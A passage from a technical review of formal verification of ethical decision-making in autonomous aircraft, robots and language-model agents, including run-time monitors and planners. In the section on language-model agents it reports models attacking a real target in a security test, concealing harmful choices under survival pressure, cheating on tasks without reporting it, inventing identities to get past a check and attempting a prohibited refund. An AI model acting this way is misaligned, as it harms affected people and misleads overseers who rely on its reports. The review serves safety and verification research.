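However, the standard is easier to meet if the agent knows less. An aircraft that cannot detect people can never knowingly land on them, so removing its camera would simplify the proof but make the aircraft more dangerous. The defence therefore works only if someone separately decides what the agent must be able to detect and how widely its planner must search.

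### What a certifier could use

Certification is an independent body's decision that a system complies with the regulations. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) stress that this is a legal judgement, not a scientific one. A certified aircraft is safe enough for the law to accept the remaining risk, but it isn't guaranteed to be safe.

Safety arguments for manned aircraft usually assume that the pilot has good intentions. For an autonomous aircraft, a certifier could instead rely on the proof that the program follows its policy for every input in the model, including rare combinations that flight tests would probably miss.

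The proof would not give the certifier a failure rate. In aviation, the limit for catastrophic failures is typically one in a billion flight hours. Suppose, using invented figures, that an aircraft has to make an emergency landing once in 100,000 hours, and that its camera fails to detect people in the chosen field once in 1,000 landings. It would then land on people about once in 100 million hours, ten times the limit, even if its agent never made a wrong choice. The certifier therefore also needs measured error rates for the sensors and the planner. Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) combined model checking with simulation for this purpose in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*.

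Fisher and colleagues add that certification often assumes a fixed list of hazards that engineers can identify in advance. An autonomous aircraft may meet hazards that aren't on the list, and its parts wear out. They propose that the aircraft carry a model of its components and a model of the conditions under which it was certified, with monitors that warn the agent when the two models no longer fit. If a sensor that should send 20 readings a second sends only 10, the agent can stop relying on it, use other sensors or notify an operator.

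Such a monitor could detect that a brake sensor has stopped sending readings, which the 2013 program would have treated as a sign that all was well. A sensor that sends wrong readings at the right rate is harder to detect, because the agent needs a description of plausible readings, and a wrong reading can still be plausible.

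## What other formal methods answer the same question?

To prove that an agent did not pass over a better plan, a formal method has to represent the plans the agent did not carry out. Ethan stores them as beliefs, which AJPF can read. Other researchers have represented these alternatives as branches in a model, values in a set, entries in a table of utilities, or plans the planner has already considered and rejected.

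### Keeping the untaken moves in the model

LTL can't express that the agent could have acted otherwise. Computation tree logic (CTL) can, because its formulas refer to all the ways a run might continue from a state:

- EX p: p is true in at least one possible next state.
- AX p: p is true in every possible next state.
- EF p: in at least one run from here, p is eventually true.
- AG p: in every run from here, p is always true.

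This helps only if the model has branches for moves the agent doesn't make. An agent program has no such branches, but a separate model can include them. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, build such a model for an unmanned aircraft that has to avoid obstacles at an airport and take off, a scenario they adapted from the Liverpool group's work. They classify the aircraft's moves using deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. With no obstacle ahead, the aircraft is obliged to move forward and take off. Moving forward is permissible in general, and turning right into an obstacle is forbidden.

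Each state of the model combines obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions. An algorithm first draws a transition from every state to every other. It then deletes the transitions that involve a forbidden action and replaces each with a loop back to the same state, because the model checker needs every state to have a successor. The paths that remain count as ethical. Ghosh and Smith put six queries to NuSMV, a general-purpose model checker:

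| Query | CTL formula | Time with 3 obstacles | Time with 40 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the aircraft take off? | EF(take_off) | 60 ms | 74 ms |
| Can it always be moving forward, stopped, turning or taking off? | EG(forward ∨ stop ∨ turn ∨ take_off) | 60 ms | 74 ms |
| Can it be stopped at some point? | EF(stop) | 58 ms | 74 ms |
| Can it get 150 metres from its starting position? | EF(distance_150) | 57 ms | 76 ms |
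| Does it never reach 250 metres? | AG(¬distance_250) | 102 ms | 116 ms |
| Can it encounter obstacle 2? | EF(obstacle_2) | 41 ms | 52 ms |

EG means that the condition is always true in at least one run. With 40 obstacles instead of 3, the queries took only 13 to 33% longer. This is weak evidence that the method scales well, because each new obstacle only lengthens the path through the model, whereas each new yes-or-no input to an agent program can double the number of cases. The query about stopping also tests nothing, since the aircraft starts out stopped.

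None of the six queries compares the aircraft's move with a permissible alternative it didn't take. The model no longer contains any forbidden moves, and it doesn't specify which of the remaining paths the aircraft will take. In effect, NuSMV is used as a planner. If EF(take_off) holds, an ethical route to take-off exists, and an engineer can find it by checking the opposite claim, AG(¬take_off), and reading the counterexample.

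Deleting forbidden moves also has the same problem as vetoes, because if the designers forbade all three landings in the low-fuel scenario, the algorithm would delete them all.

CTL could express the original requirement if the model kept every move and marked the ones the agent's program would choose:

AG(EX(chosen ∧ forbidden) → ¬EX(permissible))

This means that wherever the agent would choose a forbidden move, no permissible one is possible. To handle ranked concerns, one could write a formula for each rank, replacing "forbidden" with "violates a concern of this rank or higher" and "permissible" with "violates none of them". These formulas would compare only the worst violations, as the four published formulas for the intruder scenario do. Someone would also have to work out which moves the program chooses in every state, which is the slow part of model checking with AJPF.

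*Formal Raising* cites a 2026 follow-up in which Ghosh and Smith add changing surroundings and several agents.

### Ideal worlds

Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, combine obligations with linear time. They consider linear time simpler than branching time and argue that an AI system's obligations typically unfold along a single path. The alternatives in their logic are other worlds at the same moment. Each world is linked to one or more ideal worlds, where everything is as it should be. An action is obligatory if it happens in all of these, permissible if it happens in at least one, and forbidden if it happens in none.

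This meaning of "permissible" differs from the one needed for the landing aircraft. An ideal world might contain an empty field that the real aircraft cannot reach, so a landing can be permissible without being available. If the designers forbid all harm, landing on the road and landing in the field full of people are both forbidden, and the logic does not rank one above the other.

Priya and Rao define properties of whole systems rather than judging single choices, and check them with an automated theorem prover. One such property is a ban on using sensitive features in predictions. They applied this method to COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and to a system that predicts loan approvals. Both satisfied some of the properties but failed others concerning fairness and non-discrimination. These are useful findings about realistic systems, but they answer a different question.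 A lender could satisfy the ban on sensitive features and still turn down an applicant when a better decision was available.

### Proving instead of searching

A theorem prover uses logical rules to derive a property from a description of the agent, without checking the agent's states one by one. *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* (Mermet and Simon, 2016) shows how to prepare conflicting moral rules for such a proof.

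In their terminology, a moral rule restricts the values of a variable in certain situations. One rule limits a car to 30 km/h on ice, and another requires at least 80 km/h on a motorway out of respect for other drivers. No car can obey both on an icy motorway, so any attempt to prove that it always obeys both must fail. An "ethical rule" settles the conflict by ranking the moral rules, and the ranking can depend on the situation.

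Mermet and Simon turn the ranked rules into properties that an agent can satisfy all at once. Suppose the higher rule requires the variable V to be in the set H, and the lower rule requires it to be in the set L. The agent must then satisfy three properties:

- If the higher rule applies, V is in H.
- If only the lower rule applies, V is in L.
- If both rules apply and H ∩ L is not empty, V is in H ∩ L.

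The last property expresses that a better alternative existed. If H and L overlap, the agent could have satisfied both rules, so it has no excuse for breaking the lower one. On the icy motorway the sets do not overlap, so if caution ranks higher, the car has to stay at or below 30 km/h.

Their main example involves three agents arranging a meeting. A proposes a date, and C has to give A and B one of four reasons for declining it. C should neither hurt anyone nor lie, but avoiding hurt takes priority. Saying that C has a date with A's wife, or that A is bad at organising meetings, would hurt A. Saying that C had an accident in a car borrowed from B would hurt B. Saying that C is sick would hurt nobody.

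Mermet and Simon work out what C may tell A. The replies to B in the last column follow from the same formulas.

| True reason | C may tell A | C may tell B |
|---|---|---|
| Date with A's wife | Sick, or car accident | Date with A's wife |
| Sick | Sick | Sick |
| A organises badly | Sick, or car accident | A organises badly |
| Car accident | Car accident | Anything except the car accident |

C lies only when the truth would hurt the listener. The rules consider only whether a reply hurts the agent who receives it, so if C has a date with A's wife, it must tell B about it if asked. If C has crashed B's car, it may even invent a date with A's wife as an excuse to B. A proof that C follows the rules would still succeed in both cases.

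The main advantage of proof is that it can cover an unlimited number of cases. In Mermet and Simon's framework, an engineer describes an agent as a tree of goals. To light room n, for example, the agent first tries to enter, which should trigger a sensor, and uses the switch if that fails. The framework converts the tree into many small, independent statements for a theorem prover. Because n is a variable, one proof covers every room, whereas a model checker would need a fixed list of rooms. A similar proof could have covered any number of tasks for the walking robots' governor, where AJPF handled only three.

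The disadvantage of theorem proving is that a failed proof attempt is hard to interpret. The property may be false, or it may be true but the prover has not found a proof. A failed model check at least produces a counterexample.

Mermet and Simon derive the properties for their examples but do not report proving them for a finished agent, and they give no timings. They work through conflicts between two rules. They restrict each variable separately, so they cannot yet express a rule that lowers the speed limit on ice as the car turns more sharply. *Formal verification of moral values in MAS*, by Bonnet, Mermet and Simon, extends the method by ordering the rules according to a system of values.

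Mermet and Simon also criticise Dennis and colleagues' verification of the consequence engine, because ethics plays a role only when the agent uses a particular procedure to choose between actions. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to Ethan's ordinary plans, which have no annotations. A property that must hold in every state applies no matter which part of the program acted. But AJPF can check such properties too, so the criticism is a reason to write better formulas, not necessarily to switch to theorem proving.

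### A team of people and drones

MCMAS is a model checker for systems with several agents. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) describes its use on two teams that search a disaster area. The model has 11 agents: three drones, five human commanders, two planning programs and the environment.

In one dilemma, a drone loses contact with its server. It can wait, crash into an empty field, or hit infrastructure, other aircraft, animals or people. The model lists each action with one consequence, and the engineer gives each consequence a utility, guided by safety regulations or a code of conduct. The utilitarian principle permits only an action with the highest utility, while the do-no-harm principle permits any action whose utility is not negative.

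The published formula for this dilemma has the form

AG(evaluate_consequences_1 → AX(explain_actions_1))

The formula means that after the drone evaluates a particular set of consequences, it always moves to the state that lists the matching actions. This confirms that the model looks up the right entry, but the formula does not compare the utilities or test whether the drone then takes a permissible action. It would still hold if the engineer accidentally gave hitting people the highest utility.

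In another dilemma, a drone with a failing battery can either crash into a football stadium or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. If both actions have negative utilities, the do-no-harm principle permits neither, so the drone, like the smart home that would not evacuate at night, has no permissible choice.

Many of the other formulas deal with who is in control. For example, a commander may not take over a drone that is avoiding a collision. One formula required a commander to authorise a crash into the team's own hangar, and MCMAS returned a counterexample in which the commander refused. The researchers use such counterexamples to explain to engineers why the model rules out an action.

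MCMAS also has an operator that could help with the problem of mistaken beliefs. K(p) means that the agent knows p, which is the case when p is true in every reachable state that the agent can't tell apart from the present one. An agent can believe something false, but within the model it cannot know something false. One could therefore require

AG(land_on_road → K(no_better_site))

An aircraft would fail this check if it landed on the road without enough information to rule out a better site, but it would pass a check that used AJPF's formulas about belief. The result would still depend on the modeller, who would have to include the sites missing from the aircraft's map. The 2023 study uses K only for questions of control.

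MCMAS handled about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states and 31 formulas in 9.5 seconds, while AJPF took days to cover the robot governor's 1.7 million states. MCMAS is faster partly because it represents huge sets of states as compact diagrams, whereas AJPF runs the agent program through its states one at a time. But the model in MCMAS was written by hand, and nobody showed that a real drone's software behaves the same way. The researchers acknowledge that they have no strong measure of whether a dilemma has been resolved correctly, and an engineer judges this by looking at the results.

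### Rules as a Petri net

A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places through transitions. In the version that Dyoub and Lisi use for their care robot, each place stands for a statement, such as "the risk is high", and each transition stands for a rule. The net is fuzzy, so statements can be partly true. Each token has a truth value between 0 and 1, and each rule has a certainty factor. The truth value of a rule's conclusion is the lowest truth value among its conditions, multiplied by the rule's certainty factor.

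Suppose the patient's mental condition is good, and the severity of the illness is medium to degree 0.6 and high to degree 0.4. The robot's rules then give the following results:

| Risk | Truth of the risk level | Resulting action | Truth of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | Accept the refusal | 0.48 × 0.8 ≈ 0.38 |
| Medium | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Try again later | 0.28 × 0.7 ≈ 0.20 |

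The net therefore also assigns a value to the action the robot does not take. A checker could test whether the robot always takes the action with the highest value, but Dyoub and Lisi instead check the 12 rules for structural faults by building a graph of the situations the net can reach. Even testing for the highest value would not show that the robot chose the less unethical action. The values 0.38 and 0.20 measure how strongly the rules support each action, and a weakly supported action may still be the one that avoids the worse harm.

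### Planners that look for the best plan

Designers can build a planner that searches for the best plan under the ethical order, instead of checking an agent's choices afterwards. Grandi and colleagues do this with values written as LTL formulas. Their example is a hospital robot that finds someone in its way while delivering blood. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air-horn, which is annoying, and dangerous near an operating theatre.

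The robot's most important value is □¬dangerous, followed by □¬annoyed. Its goals are to reach its destination and to do so without delay. The designer decides where the goals rank among the values:

- On a routine delivery, the goals come last, so the robot asks.
- On an urgent delivery, the goals rank above not annoying people, so the robot sounds the horn.
- Near the operating theatre, the robot asks even if the delivery is urgent, because avoiding danger still ranks first.

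Comparing two given plans is easy, because a program can simulate both and check which values each satisfies. Finding out whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, like the utilitarian check on whole plans. Grandi and colleagues accept that a practical planner often can't guarantee a best plan. They had not yet implemented their method, which assumes that every action has a known effect and that nothing else changes.

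Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (2021), allow for uncertain effects. They use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each result of each action, along with a reward. A policy specifies what to do in every state. Their planner solves the problem

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

where V(π) is the expected reward of policy π, and ρ(π) is true if the policy satisfies a moral principle. Keeping the principle separate from the reward means that a large reward cannot make up for violating it. The "price of morality" is the largest loss of expected reward, in any state, that results from following the principle.

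They tested this in a simulation of two lanes of cars merging into one. A car with the right of way can continue or let another car in, and every time step before merging costs it 1 point. Without a moral principle, it always continues. Nashed and colleagues tried three principles, each with a tolerance τ:

- Act utilitarianism: the total expected value for the other cars must be within τ of the best total the car could achieve.
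- The Golden Rule: no other car's expected value may fall by more than τ.
- The veil of ignorance: cars in the same situation, apart from certain hidden features such as their lane, must have expected values within τ of each other.

The table shows how the tolerance affects the result, counting only policies that don't choose actions at random.

| Principle | No acceptable policy | Always lets others in | Depends on the state | Always continues |
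|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | τ below 1.8 | τ from 1.8 to 3.8 | τ of 3.8 or more |
| Golden Rule | – | – | τ below 0.48 | τ of 0.48 or more |
| Golden Rule, with an added risk of accidents | τ below 0.5 | – | – | τ of 0.5 or more |
| Veil of ignorance, with the lane hidden | τ below 1.69 | – | – | τ of 1.69 or more |

With a tolerance of zero, the utilitarian principle forbids the car from choosing an action if another would be better for the other cars overall, which is close to the requirement for the aircraft. Unlike Ethan's plan order, the principle also accounts for probabilities. A solution always exists because at least one action must have the highest total.

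The Golden Rule can leave the planner with no acceptable policy. Nashed and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it makes engineers reconsider whether to automate the task. That helps during design, but the planner on an aircraft already in flight must still choose an action. The result is also very sensitive to the tolerance. In the version with accidents, a small increase takes the planner from finding no acceptable policy to always continuing.

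Checking a scenario with four other cars, each with about 100 states, took under a second. The largest timing test had 14 agents with more than 1,700 states each. For the utilitarian principle and the Golden Rule, the worst-case computation grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling every car's states could make the check take 16 times as long. In practice, checks took much less time than the worst case because most transitions in the merging problem are impossible and the program can skip them.

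### Does such a planner still need checking?

If a planner always finds the best plan under the ethical order and the agent always follows it, no better plan is available, so □¬B(better_untried) must hold. Several things still need to be checked.

The planner is a program and may contain mistakes. If its programmer numbered the ranks in the wrong direction, as in the code listing for the brake-failure example, the planner would reliably find the worst plan. The code that compares plans can be small enough to test completely. The C program in *Formal Raising* compares actions by six properties. An action that breaks a strict rule loses to any action that breaks none, and otherwise the program compares violations rank by rank. Six properties allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of violations, and therefore 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs. A computer could check the program's answer for every pair against an independently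 written definition almost instantly.

A planner may also stop before it finds the best plan. For Grandi and colleagues' planner, there is no known quick way to confirm that a plan is the best. Confirming this is easier for decision processes. Nashed and colleagues solve theirs as linear programs, and every linear program has a paired program called its dual. If a solver supplies valid solutions to both and their values are equal, both solutions are optimal. A short program can check this, so nobody has to verify the solver.

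Errors in the planner's model of the world are harder to find. Nashed and colleagues replaced their car's predictions of how its actions affect others with a model that treated every effect as equally likely. The car then always continued under both the utilitarian principle and the Golden Rule, whatever the tolerance. Checking the planner's calculations would not reveal the error, because the car still satisfied each principle according to its own model, which no longer predicted that letting someone in would help them.

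Finally, a good planner does not help if the agent does not call it, as when Ethan tries its ordinary plans first. Checking the agent program can reveal this if the formula also covers ordinary plans. Designers who build the ethical order into a planner can therefore spend less effort verifying individual choices, but they still need to verify the program around the planner and test the planner's model.

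### AJPF and the alternatives

AJPF is slow, but the studies that use it report completed checks of agents' decision programs, with formulas that compare the chosen action with the alternatives. The other methods are faster or more general, but their published results are further from establishing whether an agent chooses an unethical plan when a better one is available.

| Method | Evidence | Scale | What the guarantee covers |
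|---|---|---|---|
| AJPF, used by Dennis and colleagues | Completed checks of agents for aircraft, robots and a smart home | Up to 1.7 million states, taking about three days per property | The agent's choices, given its beliefs, for every input in the model |
| Deontic labels with CTL, used by Ghosh and Smith | Six queries about an aircraft taking off | 40 obstacles, about 0.1 seconds per query | Which permitted routes exist, but not which one the aircraft takes |
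| Deontic temporal logic, used by Priya and Rao | Two prediction systems, which both failed some fairness properties | Whole systems instead of single decisions | System-wide rules, such as not using sensitive features |
| Proof from ranked rules, used by Mermet and Simon | Properties derived for small examples, with no completed proof reported | No timings, but could cover unlimited values | Every state of the agent as described, if the proof succeeds |
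| MCMAS, used in *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* | 31 formulas about teams of people and drones | About 7 × 10³⁸ states in 9.5 seconds | A handwritten model; the ethical formulas cover only the lookup of permitted actions |
| Fuzzy Petri net, used by Dyoub and Lisi | One set of rules for a care robot | 12 places and 12 transitions | Structural faults in the rules, but not whether the robot takes the best action |
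| Planning with ranked values, proposed by Grandi and colleagues | A worked example and proofs of difficulty, with no implementation | PSPACE-complete in the worst case | The best plan under the order, if the search finishes and the world model is right |
| Decision processes with a moral constraint, used by Nashed and colleagues | Simulated lane merging | Up to 14 agents with over 1,700 states each | The best policy that satisfies the principle, if the model is right |

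## Can the method be used on agents built on language models?

AJPF and most of its alternatives need a program, a set of rules or a handwritten model that describes how the agent decides. Many newer agents have no such description. A language-model agent is a loop of ordinary code around a large language model such as GPT-5 or Claude. The code sends the model text about the task and the situation, the model returns more text, and the code carries out any action that text calls for, such as a database query or a payment. Nobody can search every run of the language model, but the method can still work on the code around it if that code makes the final choice between plans.

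### What a language model lacks

An Ethan agent stores its beliefs, and AJPF evaluates B(p) by checking whether p follows from them. A language model has an input text and billions of numerical weights, and neither contains an entry such as "landing on the road damages infrastructure" that a checker could look up and that is certain to affect the model's choice.

A language model also has no fixed plan library. An Ethan agent's available plans all come from its library, but a language model can write new ones, so it is unclear which plans it "knows of". It may leave out the empty field in one conversation and suggest it in another where the question is worded differently.

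An agent built on a language model can have far too many states for AJPF to search. If the model composes its text from 50,000 possible word pieces, a plan of 100 pieces can take 50,000¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. The same input can also produce different plans, because the software usually picks each word piece at random, using probabilities from the model.

Some designs keep more of the BDI structure. Luckcuck and colleagues proposed that a BDI agent make all the important decisions, while neural networks do narrow jobs such as classifying images. The earlier proofs then still apply, and a network's mistakes reach the agent as false perceptions. NatBDI, described in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), is closer to a language model. Its beliefs are sentences in ordinary language, and developers write its plan library in a restricted form of it. A checker could still list the plans, but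 it would have no exact definition of when a sentence satisfies a plan's condition.

### Asking a model what it believes

Asking the model for its beliefs is an unreliable replacement for the missing store, as a study published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2026 shows. The study examined a security test in which a model had made an unauthorised attack on a real target. According to *The Indian Express*, in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often acknowledged the harm when asked. It still attacked when allowed to continue, and its written reasoning frequently treated the real target as simulated.

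Consider a formula like those for BDI agents, which means that the agent never intends an act it believes to be harmful:

□(B(harmful) → ¬I(act))

If B(harmful) means that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the act is harmful, the formula fails. If it means that the model's written reasoning describes the act as harmful, the formula can hold for the same behaviour, because the reasoning describes the target as simulated. Nothing in the model determines which definition is right. This question doesn't arise for a Gwendolen agent, because the interpreter chooses plans using the same beliefs that AJPF reads.

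Requiring the model to state its beliefs at every step does not solve the problem. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), language-model agents choose memes to post on a forum and fill in a belief, a desire and an intention each round. The paper reports that agents under little pressure acknowledged every harmful choice. When their survival was at stake, they made harmful choices more often but stopped acknowledging them. A formula about acknowledged harm would therefore be more likely to pass as the behaviour got worse. The researchers treat the stated beliefs as clues to behaviour, not as a record of what the model thinks, because language models often invent reasons afterwards.

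AISI found a similar problem when it tested models for cheating, which means completing a task by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model in these tests tried to cheat. They did not reliably report it when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. A formula that has to be reliable should therefore refer to things that ordinary code records, such as which plans the model proposed, how each was labelled and which action the code carried out.

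### The model as an unknown input

The rest of the earlier method survives better than the belief operator does. Ethan already received its emergency plans from an outside planner that nobody had verified. A language model can take the planner's place, with a small program that compares the annotated plans and selects one. The plan order stays the same, and the requirement becomes

□¬better_proposed

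where better_proposed is true if the program has selected one plan although the model also proposed a less unethical one that is still untried. A model checker can let the planner return every possible set of annotations, as described earlier for the intruder scenario, so the proof does not depend on which language model writes the plans or how its answers vary.

The cost is that "available" now means "proposed", so the proof does not cover better plans that the model never suggests.

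The same idea applies to an agent's whole workflow. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, describes AgentVerify, which places the language model inside a finite state machine and treats its output as an unpredictable choice. Suppose the code of a customer-service agent accepts only four replies from the language model: look up an order, issue a refund, ask a question or call a colleague. A model checker can follow all four at every step and prove, for example, that no refund goes out before an identity check, whatever the language model writes.

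Another tool in the survey, AgentProof, extracts the workflow graph from an agent's code and checks it for faults. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule about human approval. The tool checked graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. But this works only when the developers have fixed the workflow in advance, and many agents decide their next steps as they go.

### A small program that chooses

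*Formal Raising*, by Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump of the University of Bremen, describes a chooser of this kind. Each ethical property has a priority and may be marked as a hard rule. For every proposed action, the program receives a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the action endangers a life or involves a deliberate lie. It then compares actions much as Ethan's plan order does, starting with the highest priority, except that an action that breaks a hard rule ranks below any action that breaks none.

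Drechsler and Plump give five examples.

| Situation | One action | The other action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker asks where someone is | Tell the truth: endangers life (100) | Lie: breaks truthfulness (50) | Lie |
| An emergency requires confidential information | Keep it secret: causes serious harm (90) | Disclose it: breaks privacy (40) | Disclose it |
| Two actions satisfy the same properties | – | – | Tie |
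| One action uses a discriminatory criterion | Discriminate: breaks a hard rule | Accept a minor inconvenience | Accept the inconvenience |
| An assistant gives a user advice | Use misleading emotional pressure: breaks autonomy (70) and non-manipulation (60) | Present the facts and let the user decide | Present the facts |

The exception for lying to save a life comes from comparing the two actions, not from a rule in the program. The program can still report that the lie violated truthfulness. If two actions tie, another part of the system can ask a person, add a property or decide on non-ethical grounds.

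Hard rules need more care than the examples suggest. The program checks them before it looks at any priority, so they outrank even the protection of life. If a hard rule forbids discrimination, the program will choose an action that endangers a life over one that discriminates but endangers nobody. Some people would accept this for certain kinds of discrimination, but designers should know that marking a rule as hard has this effect. If every action breaks a hard rule, the printed comparison falls back on the priorities, so the program can still choose an action where a simple veto would rule them all out.

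The program is easy to verify. Each action has a fixed list of violation counts, and the program compares these lists from left to right, so it cannot produce the circular answers that left the walking robots' governor unable to choose. Once someone has verified the comparison for every pair, they only need to check that the loop through the proposals keeps the winner each time. This works for any number of proposals.

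Drechsler and Plump also want the results to influence how a model develops. Their title refers to "model raising", a proposal to teach language models values from the start of training instead of adding them at the end. The paper traces this proposal to Alan Turing's idea of educating a "child machine". The chooser's verdicts would become training examples, and a teacher could use ties to find cases that the current rules don't settle. Drechsler and Plump also sketch properties of whole sequences of actions, such as requiring authorisation before a dangerous action. The program could compare sequences in the same way once a monitor had determined which properties each one violates.

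The paper contains no experiment with a language model. The program receives the five situations as facts that are already labelled, and Drechsler and Plump admit that the guarantee depends on this labelling. The program cannot determine whether a piece of advice is manipulative. In the last example, if the labeller overlooks the emotional pressure, the program ranks both actions equally and reports a tie. If the labeller also wrongly marks the honest advice as a violation, the program selects the manipulation, and the proof that it follows the priorities remains valid.

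### Checking a plan before the agent acts

A model checker could supply some of the labels the chooser uses by testing, for each concern, whether a proposed plan ever violates it. This requires translating the plan into a finite model, which researchers have so far mostly done with language models.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simplified set of planning problems. Each plan came with a plain-language description of its actions. A language model turned every fact into a true-or-false variable, every action into a change that happens only if its conditions are met, and the order of the actions into numbered stages. It also wrote the formula ◇goal, which means that the goal is eventually reached, and the model checker NuSMV then determined whether the plan satisfies it. For comparison, the researchers asked the same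 language models to judge the plans directly.

| Model and method | No usable result | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% |
| GPT-5, judging directly | 0% | 99.59% |
| GPT-4o, with NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% |
| GPT-4o, judging directly | 0% | 80.37% |

Adding the model checker made the results worse. If cases without a usable result count as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV was right about 89% of the time, and it took three times as long as GPT-5 alone. NuSMV searches exactly, but it was searching GPT-5's translation of each plan, and Ramani and colleagues found that some translations passed the check without fully matching the original.

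*Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies translation as the main bottleneck in the field. On one benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's descriptions of planning problems were well-formed but only 24.8% were correct, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2% correct. Newer models probably do better. But a parser can only detect badly formed translations, so a well-formed one with the wrong meaning goes straight to the checker.

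It would be safer for people to write the conditions and effects of each action once and test them carefully. The language model would then supply only a sequence of actions, which ordinary code could translate. This would suit a warehouse robot with 20 known actions better than an assistant that can run any program on a computer. The survey reports that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas large software tasks can take hundreds.

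People can also check the rules before the search. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning assistant based on GPT-4. In one example, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives to another room one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. The system extracts such rules from the user's request, translates them into LTL and then back into ordinary language, and asks the user to confirm them. A model checker tests GPT-4's plan against the rules and returns any violations. GPT-4 can make up to three attempts before the user has to change something.

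Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions. They rated the full system significantly better than GPT-4 alone for output quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. When they could not correct the translated rules, five gave up after at most two attempts. The study measured opinions and did not report how often the plans were correct.

Confirming a rule in ordinary language does not guarantee that the formula is right. The template for VeriPlan's translations includes a dinner party at six o'clock on Wednesday. In the notation used here, its printed formula is:

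□(wednesday ∧ six_pm) → ◇dinner_party

The □ covers only the condition, which is the same mistake as in the printed formula for the robot beside the hole. The formula requires a party only if it is six o'clock on Wednesday at every moment of the plan, so any ordinary plan satisfies it, with or without a party. Moving the bracket would not be enough, because ◇ would still allow the party to happen on Thursday. The correct formula is □((wednesday ∧ six_pm) → dinner_party). A user who sees only "there is a dinner party on Wednesday at six" would have no reason to object.

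VeriPlan also lets users make a rule softer with a slider. If a plan breaks a soft rule, VeriPlan notifies the user but still counts the plan as valid. Unlike Ethan, VeriPlan can therefore accept such a plan even if another plan would break no soft rules.

### Enforcing rules as the agent acts

Other systems are run-time monitors that check each action just before the agent carries it out.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the system asks the user to confirm. Other possible responses are to stop, to make the language model reconsider, or to carry out a substitute action.

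Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agent. The rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs written by a coding agent and prevented every traffic violation in eight driving scenarios. Without the rules, a household robot carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79% of the time, depending on the category. With them it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules instead, they missed about 29% of the dangers.

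Some rules depend on the order of several actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that records an agent's past actions and their results. One of its rules lets a shop's agent open an order only after the agent has looked up the customer's identity and the order has been shown to belong to that customer. As the language model writes each action, a logic solver checks whether it would break a rule. If so, the system makes the model write a different action.

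In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund although its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, the model refused the request and passed the case to a person. The table shows the overall results for two models.

| Model | Obeyed the rules, without and with Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
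|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

The figure of 100% follows from the design, since the system never lets a forbidden action through. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, because stricter rules could easily have reduced the number. For example, in another experiment in the survey, on the same family of tasks, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. They found other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identities to get past a check. The survey attributes Agent-C's better result to the way it replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one instead of only blocking it. Each result comes from a single study, so the comparison is tentative.

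Replacing an action is closer to the ethical requirement than blocking it, but Agent-C accepts any permitted action that the language model is likely to write and does not search for the least unethical alternative. If every action breaks a rule, Agent-C cannot supply a replacement, a weakness it shares with Arkin's governor.

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, do make a limited comparison. Their system uses GPT-4o to extract LTL rules from policy documents and gives each rule a weight learned from data. A language model with a set of tools then determines which facts hold in the present situation. From the weights and facts, the system calculates one probability for the situation with the action and one for the situation without it. It permits the action if

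P(with the action) − P(without the action) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that users can adjust. The comparison is thus with doing nothing, and not with the agent's other plans. In tests on web-browsing agents, ShieldAgent detected 90.1% of rule violations, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. These are good results for a filter, but a proof that depended on its labels would start from facts that are sometimes wrong.

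A run-time rule could include the full comparison. When the agent is about to act, the code would prompt the language model for several alternatives, label them all, and run a verified chooser. None of these three systems is built this way.

### Does the verified part matter if the labels are wrong?

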